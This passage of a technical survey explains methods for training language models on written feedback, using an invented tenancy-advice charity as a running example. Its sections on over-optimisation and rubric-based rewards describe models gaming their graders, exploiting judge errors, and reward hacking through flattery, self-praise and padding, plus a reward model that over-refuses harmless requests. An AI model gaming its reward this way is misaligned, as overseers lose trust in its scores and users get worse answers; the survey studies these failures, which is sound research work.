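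For a deployer, the main limitation is that a model writes the comments when the system is running. That model learned from the annotators how people criticise answers in general. If it doesn't know tenancy law, it won't flag the 28-day answer. A deployer could give its own comments directly to the edit model, but the study didn't test that.

### A handful of demonstrations

Sometimes a developer has only a few good examples. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) trained models on fewer than ten demonstrations in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. Their method, DITTO, starts with brief fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and DITTO treats the demonstration as better than all of them. Seven demonstrations and ten answers per prompt would give 70 preference pairs. After a round of DPO on these pairs, the model writes new answers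 and the process repeats.

In later rounds, the method also uses older answers. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with the current model's answer, 20% compare a demonstration with an answer from an earlier round, and 10% compare a later round's answer with an earlier one, assuming that the model is improving. Including older answers reduces the risk of overfitting to so few examples.

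When imitating particular authors' styles, DITTO had a win rate 11 percentage points higher than fine-tuning on average. Its win rate was 18 points higher than GPT-4's with the demonstrations in the prompt, although DITTO used a far smaller model. In a study with 16 people who edited emails to their own taste, DITTO beat fine-tuning by 12 points and prompts the participants wrote themselves by 28.

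These tests measure style, for which a person's own writing is the standard by definition. The same isn't true of legal advice. The model may already answer many of the charity's questions correctly, but DITTO would still treat those answers as worse than the caseworker's. That could teach the model to sound like the caseworker without teaching it to establish the tenancy first.

### The charity's record as training examples

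The completed record in the constructed charity example could become any of the following.

| Training example | What goes into it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction in the prompt | "Establish the type of tenancy before naming a deadline" | Severity. Other deployers also get no benefit |
| Fine-tuning example | The tenant's question and the corrected answer | The 28-day answer, the reason it was wrong, severity |
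| Preference pair | The question, with the corrected answer preferred to the 28-day answer | The reason, severity |
| Edit cost | The 28-day answer and the number of words the caseworker changed | The correction, the reason, severity |
| Rewrite from the comment | The question and the answer that a model writes after reading "It gives the type B deadline without establishing the type" | The comment itself, and anything in it that the rewrite missed |
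| Demonstrations | Caseworkers' own answers to this question and a few others | The reason, and which features of the answers matter |

The most serious loss is the reason for the correction. The corrected answer gives both deadlines, asks the tenant which type of tenancy she has, and tells her to work to the 14-day deadline and call if she isn't sure. A model could learn from this to establish the facts before naming a deadline. It could equally learn to give two deadlines every time, end every answer with a question, or tell everyone to call. In the comment, the caseworker explained which of these they meant, which can't be worked out from a single example.

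The developer can convey some of the reason for the correction by using the comment to write more examples. In one, the tenant says she has a type A tenancy, and in another she says it is type B. In both, the model should give the right deadline without asking about the tenancy again. If she asks about something with the same deadline for everyone, the model should give the date without asking which type she has. Each example can also become a preference pair, such as one in which "28 days" is preferred to "14 days" for a type B tenant. A caseworker needs to check all the examples, because a misread comment would now produce several wrong ones instead of one.

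Severity is easier to restore, at least roughly, because the developer can give an example more weight in the loss. Correcting a wrong eviction deadline can then count for more than correcting a clumsy greeting. But too much weight on a few examples can make the model repeat them where they don't belong, and the developer still has to choose the weights by judgement and test the result. Other methods train on the comment itself instead of converting it.

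## Training reward models on written criticism

A developer can collect corrections before training starts, but reinforcement learning also needs a score for every answer the model writes during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had a small model write eight answers to each of eight prompts at every step. That makes 64 judgments a step and about 100,000 in a full run. A caseworker who spent two minutes on each would need more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work. She couldn't score the answers in advance, because they change as the model trains.

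The developer therefore needs a reward model that learns from a limited number of the caseworker's judgments and scores the answers the caseworker hasn't judged. It can learn from written comments as well as from choices between answers.

### Over-optimisation

Suppose the charity's caseworkers praise answers that tell tenants to call, and the grader learns to reward every mention of calling. At first the model adds a useful phone number. Later it adds one to every paragraph, and its score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

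This is over-optimisation. According to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it for learned reward models and found that true quality rises, peaks and then declines. *Rubric Dropout* reports the same pattern in a model trained on medical questions and tested on new ones. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the judge used in training kept rising to 72%.

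Ye and Benton give a rough estimate of when training against a stand-in should help. For one small step,

change in the expert's average score ≈ η × E[R × A]

where R is the expert's score for an answer, A is how far the stand-in's score for it exceeds the stand-in's average for that prompt, and η is the size of the step. E is the average over the answers the model currently writes. If both graders tend to favour the same answers, the expert's score should rise. But training changes the answers, so the stand-in soon has to grade text unlike anything it learned from, and it agrees with the expert less and less. Estimates of this kind proved too optimistic, and usually predicted improvement even when the expert's score was falling.

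### Updating the grader with fresh comments

Ye and Benton tested whether comments on recent answers could keep a stand-in grader accurate. Instead of human experts, they used a stronger language model, which wrote a detailed critique of each text and scored it out of 100.

In one task, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, learned to plan the best first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert for that task. The stand-in grader started as a copy of the model in training. The procedure was a loop:

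1. Train the model against the stand-in grader.
2. Stop when the expert's score starts to fall, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. Collect the expert's comments on answers that the model writes now.
4. Update the grader with those comments, then resume training.

When to stop training matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. They had the expert check 100 answers every 50 steps when they updated the grader through its prompt. When they fine-tuned the grader instead, they updated it every few hundred steps without waiting for a fall.

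They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

(score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

Training directly on the expert's own scores gave the best result, raising the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. A method that recovers 35% of that gap for stories therefore gains about 14 points. The table also shows how many times fewer expert judgments each method used than direct training.

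| How the grader learned | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No updates | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric in its prompt | Up to 35%, about 50 times fewer | About 35%, about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, smaller sets | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, largest set | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

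A strong model compared the expert's assessments of ten texts with the stand-in's, then wrote a rubric to bring the two closer. The rubric helped with stories, but mostly in the first round. With Haiku, it did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Most of the expert's judgments were used to check for over-optimisation and to choose between rubrics, so very few helped improve the grader.

Fine-tuning taught the grader to reproduce the expert's whole critique as well as the score. The smallest set for stories started with 3,000 critiques and gained 1,500 more in each round. At six minutes a comment, the first 3,000 would take 300 hours, which is too much for one charity but only ten hours each if 30 deployers shared the work. Starting with far fewer could make the grader worse, because fine-tuning on a small set reduced its agreement with the expert.

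Ye and Benton also tried the approach behind GEPA, which is to rewrite the prompt of the model that answers. It recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% of it for research plans, a much weaker result than Agrawal and colleagues got in their tests.

### What comments add to scores

With a story grader trained only on the expert's scores, over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round, even though the grader had as many expert judgments as the largest fine-tuning set. Each update made the grader agree with the expert again, but only briefly. The grader trained on full critiques remained reliable through rounds of 800 steps.

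However, the comparison changes two things at once. The scores-only grader produced just a number, while the other grader wrote an assessment before scoring. Some of the second grader's advantage may come from writing the assessment, and the rest from the expert's words.

Ye and Benton recovered about 80% of the gap by using an expert's comments to train the grader, whether or not they included the expert's scores. They showed the grader the comments on a story and had it write its own assessment and score. They discarded assessments that mentioned the comments, then trained the grader to produce the rest without seeing the comments. If the result holds for people, a caseworker can skip the mark out of 100 and spend the time on the comment.

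The comments also needed to be recent. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the beginning, graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap for stories, but the first-round grader, which was based on comments only on the original model's stories, did not. Having the expert comment on the texts the stand-in found hardest to grade, instead of random texts, made no difference to the rubrics.

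These results are promising for developers who can get detailed comments, but they come from two tasks and only one or two runs of each method. The expert that taught the grader also measured the final quality, so recovering the gap shows that the model learned to produce what that expert rates highly. A caseworker would write much less feedback than Claude Opus did. The quality of stories and research plans is a matter of judgement, and nobody tested whether such a grader would reliably learn a fact like the 14-day deadline.

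### Scoring answers with a rubric

After fine-tuning, a grader's standards sit in its weights, where nobody can read them. A rubric keeps them in a list. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Rubrics as Rewards*, the basic reward is

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. An LLM judge decides each cᵢ. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which the rubric words as something the answer avoids.

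The charity could write its criteria from the comments in its feedback records. In this invented example, the tenant hasn't said which type of tenancy she has. The last column scores an answer that matches the correction except that it swaps the deadlines for type A and type B tenancies.

| Criterion | Weight | Original answer | Corrected answer | Deadlines swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
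| Asks which type of tenancy it is | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the right deadline for each type | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tells a tenant who isn't sure to work to 14 days | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids giving one deadline for everybody | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses plain words | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The swapped answer tells a type A tenant that she has 28 days. She could lose her home because of this error, yet the answer still scores 0.74 because it does well on the other criteria. The charity could prevent this by setting the score to zero whenever a deadline is wrong.

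Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a separate rubric for each prompt and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Training with rubrics beat training on a judge's unguided score by up to 31%. The best results came from showing the judge the rubric and asking for one overall score, rather than adding up the weights of individual criteria. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "is concise", did worse because it left out what each question required.

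Rubrics worked better when they drew on expert knowledge. On a subset of HealthBench, training with rubrics that a model wrote unaided gave a score of 32.0%, hardly better than having the judge compare each answer with a reference answer (31.7%). When the model could see the reference answers while writing the rubrics, the score rose to 35.9%, about the same as with physicians' rubrics (34.8%). A caseworker's corrected answer might therefore be enough for a model to draft a useful rubric.

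Removing the pitfalls from model-written rubrics did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at anticipating which mistakes matter. Deployers' reports could help show which ones do, since they describe mistakes a model has already made.

### How models game a rubric

A model can raise its rubric score by exploiting the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many of those judgements a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

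With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, in similar proportions:

- They accepted part of a criterion that required several things (36%).
- They credited something that the answer only implied (35%).
- They accepted a related point in place of the one required (29%).

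The charity can reduce the first kind of mistake by awarding separate marks for asking about the tenancy and for giving the right deadlines.

These findings also cast some doubt on the gains reported by Gunjal and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing. But their models also improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where the score hardly depends on the judge.

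A stronger judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves something out. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the model given medical training with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

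One likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and the panel consisted of models, not doctors.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies flattery, self-praise and padding as further forms of reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training.

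Yang and colleagues left out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model wouldn't earn the same easy marks every time. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with about half the criteria left out. Both runs peaked near step 200 at similar scores, so stopping there would have helped more than leaving out criteria did. The charity would probably want to exempt the criterion about deadlines, because an answer with swapped deadlines would get full marks whenever that criterion was left out.

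To know when to stop training, the developer needs a measure that the training doesn't optimise. An outside panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a cheaper measure. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns to answer as if the rubric were in the prompt. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

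### Rewards for passages and named qualities

An early alternative to giving the whole answer a single score was to score different errors separately. Wu and colleagues, in work from 2023, trained several reward models, each for a different category of error (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*). The labels marked passages shorter than a sentence, according to *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026). For the charity, one model could penalise the wrong deadline while another scored the tone.

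This requires the developer to choose the categories in advance. Torne and colleagues let annotators name their own. Watching two attempts by a robot to set a table, an annotator might prefer one for speed and the other for carefulness. A single reward model receives the name of the quality along with the attempt, and learns from the Bradley–Terry loss summed over the qualities:

loss = −Σₖ log σ( r(better on k | k) − r(worse on k | k) )

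The model can treat "fast" and "efficient" as similar because k is a phrase rather than a category number. The method beat training on success labels or overall preferences by 38 percentage points across six robot tasks, two of them simulated.

Caseworkers could use the same format to say that one answer is more accurate and the other kinder. They would still have to say how much accuracy matters compared with kindness. Torne and colleagues don't fix that trade-off during training. Their robot learns to aim for a given score on each quality, and the user can change the target scores later. The researchers did not test the method on written answers.

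### Preferences that people can read and edit

Even when qualities are judged separately, a reward model may learn the wrong thing from people's choices. If annotators often prefer confident answers, it may learn to reward confidence. Wojtowicz and colleagues put such inferences into words so that people can correct them.

Their method asks a language model for reasons to pick each of two options, repeats this for many pairs, and condenses the reasons into a short list of dimensions. For films, these include emotional depth and suspense. After someone chooses a film, the program displays up to three statements about what the choice suggests, such as that the person loves suspense, and the person can edit them. It then estimates the person's preferences θ by minimising

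−Σ log σ(θ · u) + (μ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖²

plus a small penalty on large values of θ. Here u is the difference between the chosen and rejected options on each dimension, θ̄ is what the edits say about the person's preferences, and μ sets how much the edits count.

The researchers tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. Using the named dimensions instead of the same number of random ones raised accuracy on unseen choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows how much the edits added to that.

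| What participants could do | Dilemmas | Films |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep or delete each statement | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change how strong each preference is | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most when the program had seen only a few choices. The −0.7 could be due to chance, but there is no sign that deleting statements about films improved the predictions. Participants in that group still preferred the edited summary of their tastes to the unedited one. So a caseworker's approval of a reward model's stated preferences would not be enough to show that it grades well, and the developer would still have to test it on new answers.

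The method may also be harder to apply to chatbots. Fifteen named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between chatbot answers, compared with about 15–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. No participants edited preferences about chatbot answers, and the researchers did not use the edited preferences to train a language model. Still, a caseworker who read "prefers answers that give one firm date" could object before training started, which isn't possible with an ordinary reward model.

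### Reward models from live conversations

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on WildChat conversations without asking anyone for feedback. They had a language model infer from each user's next message how satisfied the user was. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% expressed no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After discarding unclear cases from the full collection, they kept about 186,000 answers, each with one of four labels: rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) or explicit satisfaction (4).

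Since these labels don't come in pairs, the reward model can't use the Bradley–Terry formula. It instead learns the probability that the label y is higher than each of the first three levels, and its score is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, the score has a fixed meaning, so a developer can compare scores across questions.

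The version with 8 billion weights did worse than most conventional reward models on RewardBench, a widely used test. It did better than all of them on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style or length sways a reward model. It scored 69.7% there, and the next best model scored 62.8%. Feedback from ten times as many users gave better results for the same amount of data, which agrees with the finding by Jin and colleagues.

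The researchers then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6% when it wrote new answers throughout training, but only to 58.6% when all the answers were written before training began.

Users sometimes complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and the researchers corrected 572 labels that reflected such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. These few corrections raised the smaller reward model's accuracy on requests that deserve a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But they lowered its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The paper's discussion does not address this drop.

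The method converts written criticism into one of four levels, and the reward model is trained on the level without the text of the criticism. "No, I have 14 days with my tenancy" becomes a 2. "Is that for my kind of tenancy?" could become a 3 because the method treats relevant follow-up questions as positive engagement, even though the tenant may be pointing to something the answer left out. A developer with deployers' feedback records could replace these guesses with caseworkers' own verdicts and train on the same four levels.

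## Training directly on comments

A comment in the prompt can improve one answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user would still get the unimproved answer. Fine-tuning on rewritten answers is one way to make the improvement last. The methods below use the comment itself during training. They all assume that a model answers better when it has read a comment, and that training can make it answer the same way without one.

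Most of the studies compare their method with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program or judge scores each one. Training then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer more likely if the answer scored above average, and less likely if it scored below.

### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

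Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train what they call a feedback-conditional policy. ("Policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses what to output.) They put the comment in front of the prompt and train the model to produce the answer that received it, whether that answer was good or bad. Over all the records, training maximises the average of

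log π(y | x, c)

where x is the prompt, y is the original answer, c is the comment on it, and π is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The model learns what kind of answer draws what kind of comment. When someone uses it, the developer puts a favourable comment in front of the question, such as "Gives the right deadline for each tenancy", and the model writes an answer to match.

With enough data, the trained model would follow the rule

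π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p(c | x, y)

where π_ref is the model before training and p(c | x, y) is the probability that a reviewer would write comment c about answer y. To use invented numbers for the constructed charity example, suppose the original model asks about the tenancy in 30% of its answers and says "28 days" in the other 70%. A caseworker would write the favourable comment about 90% of the answers that ask and, by mistake, 5% of the others. Asking for that comment raises the share of good answers from 30% to 89%. If the original model asked only 1% of the time, the share would rise to just 15%. Luo and colleagues hope to do better than this in practice, because a model that understands language might combine the praised features of several mediocre answers.

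In a further stage, the model is given favourable comments and writes new answers, a reviewer comments on those answers, and the model trains on the reviewer's comments rather than the favourable ones. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. GPT-5-nano wrote all the comments.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
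| Feedback-conditional policy, stored comments | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, then fresh comments | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The method performs about as well as training on scores. The model clearly learned what the comments meant, since it solved 68.5% of one set of mathematics problems when asked for an answer that would earn full praise and 17.1% when asked for one that would be called incoherent. Despite the paper's title, the researchers still used scores. They kept only problems to which the model had given both right and wrong answers, and used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to decide which comments counted as favourable.

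### The model as its own teacher

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, needs no favourable comment at the time of use. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's predictions. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, both are the same model, but only the teacher sees the comment:

1. The model answers a question.
2. Someone, or a program, comments on the answer.
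3. The model receives the question and the comment, and goes through its original answer token by token. At each position it works out how likely every possible next token is, now that it knows about the comment. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the model without the comment moves towards those probabilities.

The loss is

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π̄(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) )

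Here t is a position in the answer, y₍<t₎ is everything the model wrote before it, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The bar over the second π means training treats the teacher's probabilities as a fixed target. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore comments.

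For a token yₜ that the model actually wrote, the direction of the push is

Aₜ = log π(yₜ | x, c, y₍<t₎) − log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

which researchers call the token's advantage. It is negative if the comment makes the token less likely and positive if it makes the token more likely. In GRPO, the advantage is the answer's score minus the group's average score, so it is the same for every token. Deciding which parts of an answer deserve the credit or blame is called credit assignment, and SDPO does it token by token.

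Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on 131 programming-contest problems, using program-generated error messages and failed tests as the comments. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers reached 42.7%. SDPO also harmed the model's other abilities slightly less than either alternative, although the model's average on four unrelated tests still fell from 43.5 to 42.4.

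Some of the gain came from what the comments contained and some from applying them token by token. When the researchers averaged the token advantages into one number per answer, the model still beat GRPO, but by less. The comments also worked much better alongside a correct solution that the model had found in another attempt. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with the programs' output alone, 42.6% with the solution alone and 48.3% with both. Deployers should probably send a correction along with a comment when they can.

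### One comment, token by token

In the constructed charity example, the chatbot answered "You have 28 days to respond" and then gave sound advice on how to reply. The caseworker's comment begins "It gives the type B deadline without establishing the type." The leaflet in the prompt lists both deadlines, so a model that reads the comment has enough information to write a better answer. The invented probabilities below illustrate how SDPO would treat the original answer.

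| Token in the original answer | Without the comment | With the comment | Advantage | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "28" | 70% | 14% | −1.61 | A better answer would start with "14 days for type A" |
| "days" | 99% | 99% | 0 | Nothing else fits after a number |
| "to" (respond) | 80% | 20% | −1.39 | After "28 days", a better answer would say "for type B" |
| "Reply", which opens the advice | 50% | 55% | +0.10 | The comment doesn't object to the advice |

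The loss covers likely alternative tokens as well as the ones the chatbot wrote. If the comment raises the probability of "14" from 10% to 75% in the first position, and of "for" from 5% to 70% after "28 days", training makes both tokens more likely. This moves the model towards the better answer even though nobody wrote one.

A single score doesn't capture these distinctions. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. If the right answer scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the 28-day answer has an advantage of −0.25. "28", "days" and every word of the sound advice all get that same advantage. Over many answers, the advice would also appear in some of the right ones, where training would make it more likely again, so GRPO can eventually separate the advice from the error. But if all four answers were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model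 would learn nothing from them.

The second half of the caseworker's comment, however, "Hers is type A, so she has 14 days", is true but includes information that isn't in the tenant's question. A teacher given this comment would assign nearly all the probability to "14 days to respond". The student, which isn't given the comment, would then learn to tell every tenant with an eviction notice that they have 14 days. To avoid this, the developer could remove facts about the individual case from the comment or add them to the prompt, which both teacher and student receive.

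### How the wording changes the lesson

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested what information the teacher needs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems, with a larger model, QwQ-32B, as the critic. The critic, which had the reference solution, copied the correct steps of each attempt, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there in the same style.

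The trained model got 35.8% of its attempts right on 30 new problems, compared with 30.6% when the teacher saw the reference solution instead of the critique, and 19.7% for GRPO. These figures are probably too high, because each is the best result from any point in training, chosen on the test problems themselves. Thirty problems are also too few to put much weight on the five-point gap between the critique and the reference solution.

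The token advantages help to explain why a correct solution can be a poor comment. It usually differs from the model's attempt in wording and method, so the teacher disagreed with almost every token, even when the attempt was right. Two other forms of comment also failed in the examples that Kara and Ersoy examined:

- If the critic quoted the wrong step in full and then corrected it, the teacher tended to copy the quotation, and the error became more likely.
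- If the critic wrote only that a step was correct, without repeating it, the teacher drifted towards other wordings, and the correct step became less likely.

Kara and Ersoy suggest that both failures come from models' tendency to continue text already in the prompt, although they didn't test this directly. Hübotter and colleagues had similarly found that including the model's own attempt in the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%. Even with a suitable comment, some correct tokens become less likely, but their probabilities shift far less than those of wrong tokens, according to Gensyn's blog post about the study, *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*.

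For a deployer, the most useful text to give the teacher may therefore be the original answer with only the faulty passage replaced. If the caseworker edited lightly, the feedback record already contains this. A form that pastes "28 days" into the comment and adds "this is wrong" could make the model more likely to repeat the error.

### Learning from the second attempt

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let the model write a second answer after reading the comment, then train it to give that answer at the first attempt. Their self-distillation objective raises

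A · log π(y₁ | x), with A = R(y₁) − average R(y₀)

where y₀ is a first attempt, y₁ is a second attempt, R is a score for correctness or quality, and x is the original prompt without the comment. A positive A makes the second attempt more likely as a first answer, and a negative A makes it less likely.

Comparing second attempts with the average first attempt, rather than with each other, lets the model learn even when every second attempt is right. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and comments make all eight second attempts right. Each second attempt then has an A of 0.75. If the second attempts were compared with each other instead, each would have an A of 0 and the model would learn nothing.

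The paper's other objective is feedback modelling, in which the model learns to predict the comment. It minimises

−log π(c | x, y)

for each comment c on an answer y. Song and colleagues add this loss, with an adjustable weight, to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. Predicting criticism doesn't directly teach the model to answer, but it gives training something to work with when almost every answer scores zero. It also lets the model criticise and revise its own answers later, which helped for a few rounds before the gains levelled off.

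Llama 3.1 8B was trained using comments written by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The table shows the quality of the trained model's first attempts, made without any comments.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, no comments | GRPO, two attempts with comments | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
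| Mathematics (MATH500, trained on DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Stories (LitBench, 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Varied writing (WritingBench, 1 to 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

On the puzzles, including comments in training did not by itself improve the model's first attempts. The model learned to use a comment when it had one, but needed the extra objectives to improve without one. The gains were much smaller in mathematics, where the test problems were less like the training problems. Replacing each comment with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect made self-distillation less effective.

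*Critique-GRPO: Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines comments and scores in a similar way. When all of the model's answers to a question are wrong, the model revises them using critiques. GRPO then trains on the scores of the original answers and some of the revisions as one group, with extra weight on correct revisions that the model would have been unlikely to write. On Qwen3-8B, the method raised average accuracy across eight reasoning tasks by about 4.5% over ordinary GRPO.

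The study also tested whether critiques helped a model solve problems that it kept failing after ordinary GRPO. When told that its solution was wrong, the model revised it correctly on 7% of these problems, and adding the right final answer made no difference. With step-by-step critiques from another model, it revised its solution correctly on 55%, although only 60% of those critiques were valid.

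### Follow-up messages from real users

Programs and language models wrote the comments in all these experiments. The closest test with real people is in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) applied SDPO to ordinary conversations, treating each user's next message as the comment on the answer before it. Their main data were 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat selected because users complained or asked for changes. These gave about 50,000 pairs of an answer and a follow-up message. They also trained one model on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

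| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
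| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

The gains are mostly small, and two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, improved by less than two points on every test. But the training used no ratings, rewritten answers or reward model, and the messages were about answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the model being trained. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement can't have come from imitating the answers.

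It is less clear how much of the gain came from what users wrote. Comparing the model before and after training doesn't separate the effect of the messages' content from the effect of asking the model to reconsider an answer. Jin and colleagues separated these effects for rewritten answers and found that most of the gain came from rewriting alone. A useful control would be to train another copy of the model with the follow-up messages shuffled between conversations.

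The token advantages in Buening and colleagues' examples depend on what the user says. "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" became less likely after a user asked for a more formal email, but word probabilities hardly changed after a user switched subjects and asked for 27 times 4.

### What would carry over to deployers

A deployer's comments would differ from most of these in number, timing and purpose. The table compares what each method used.

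| Method | Source of the comments | Score for each answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback-conditional policy | GPT-5-nano | Not in the training loss, but used to select data |
| SDPO on programming problems | Test programs | Not in the training loss, but used to identify correct solutions |
| Reinforcement learning from text feedback | Qwen3-235B | Required |
| Critique-GRPO | A model or a simple rule | Required |
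| SDPO on conversations | Chat users | Not required |

The main obstacle is the number of fresh comments needed. In the main experiment by Luo and colleagues, the model wrote 8,192 answers in each round of the later stage, and GPT-5-nano commented on all of them. At six minutes a comment, caseworkers would need more than 800 hours for one round. Caseworkers could supply the stored comments for the earlier stage, but training with that stage alone did slightly worse than fine-tuning on correct answers.

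The methods that require a score are hard to use for a different reason. A program can check the answer to a puzzle, but the charity would need a reliable grader for housing advice.

SDPO on stored records looks the most practical, because it needs one comment per answer and the developer can apply it long after the conversation. A caseworker who knows the rule may also write more useful comments than a chat user irritated by the format, but there would be far fewer comments from caseworkers. Buening and colleagues used 50,000 messages, and none of these experiments tests whether a few hundred expert comments can teach a model a fact such as an eviction deadline.

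### Comments that do harm

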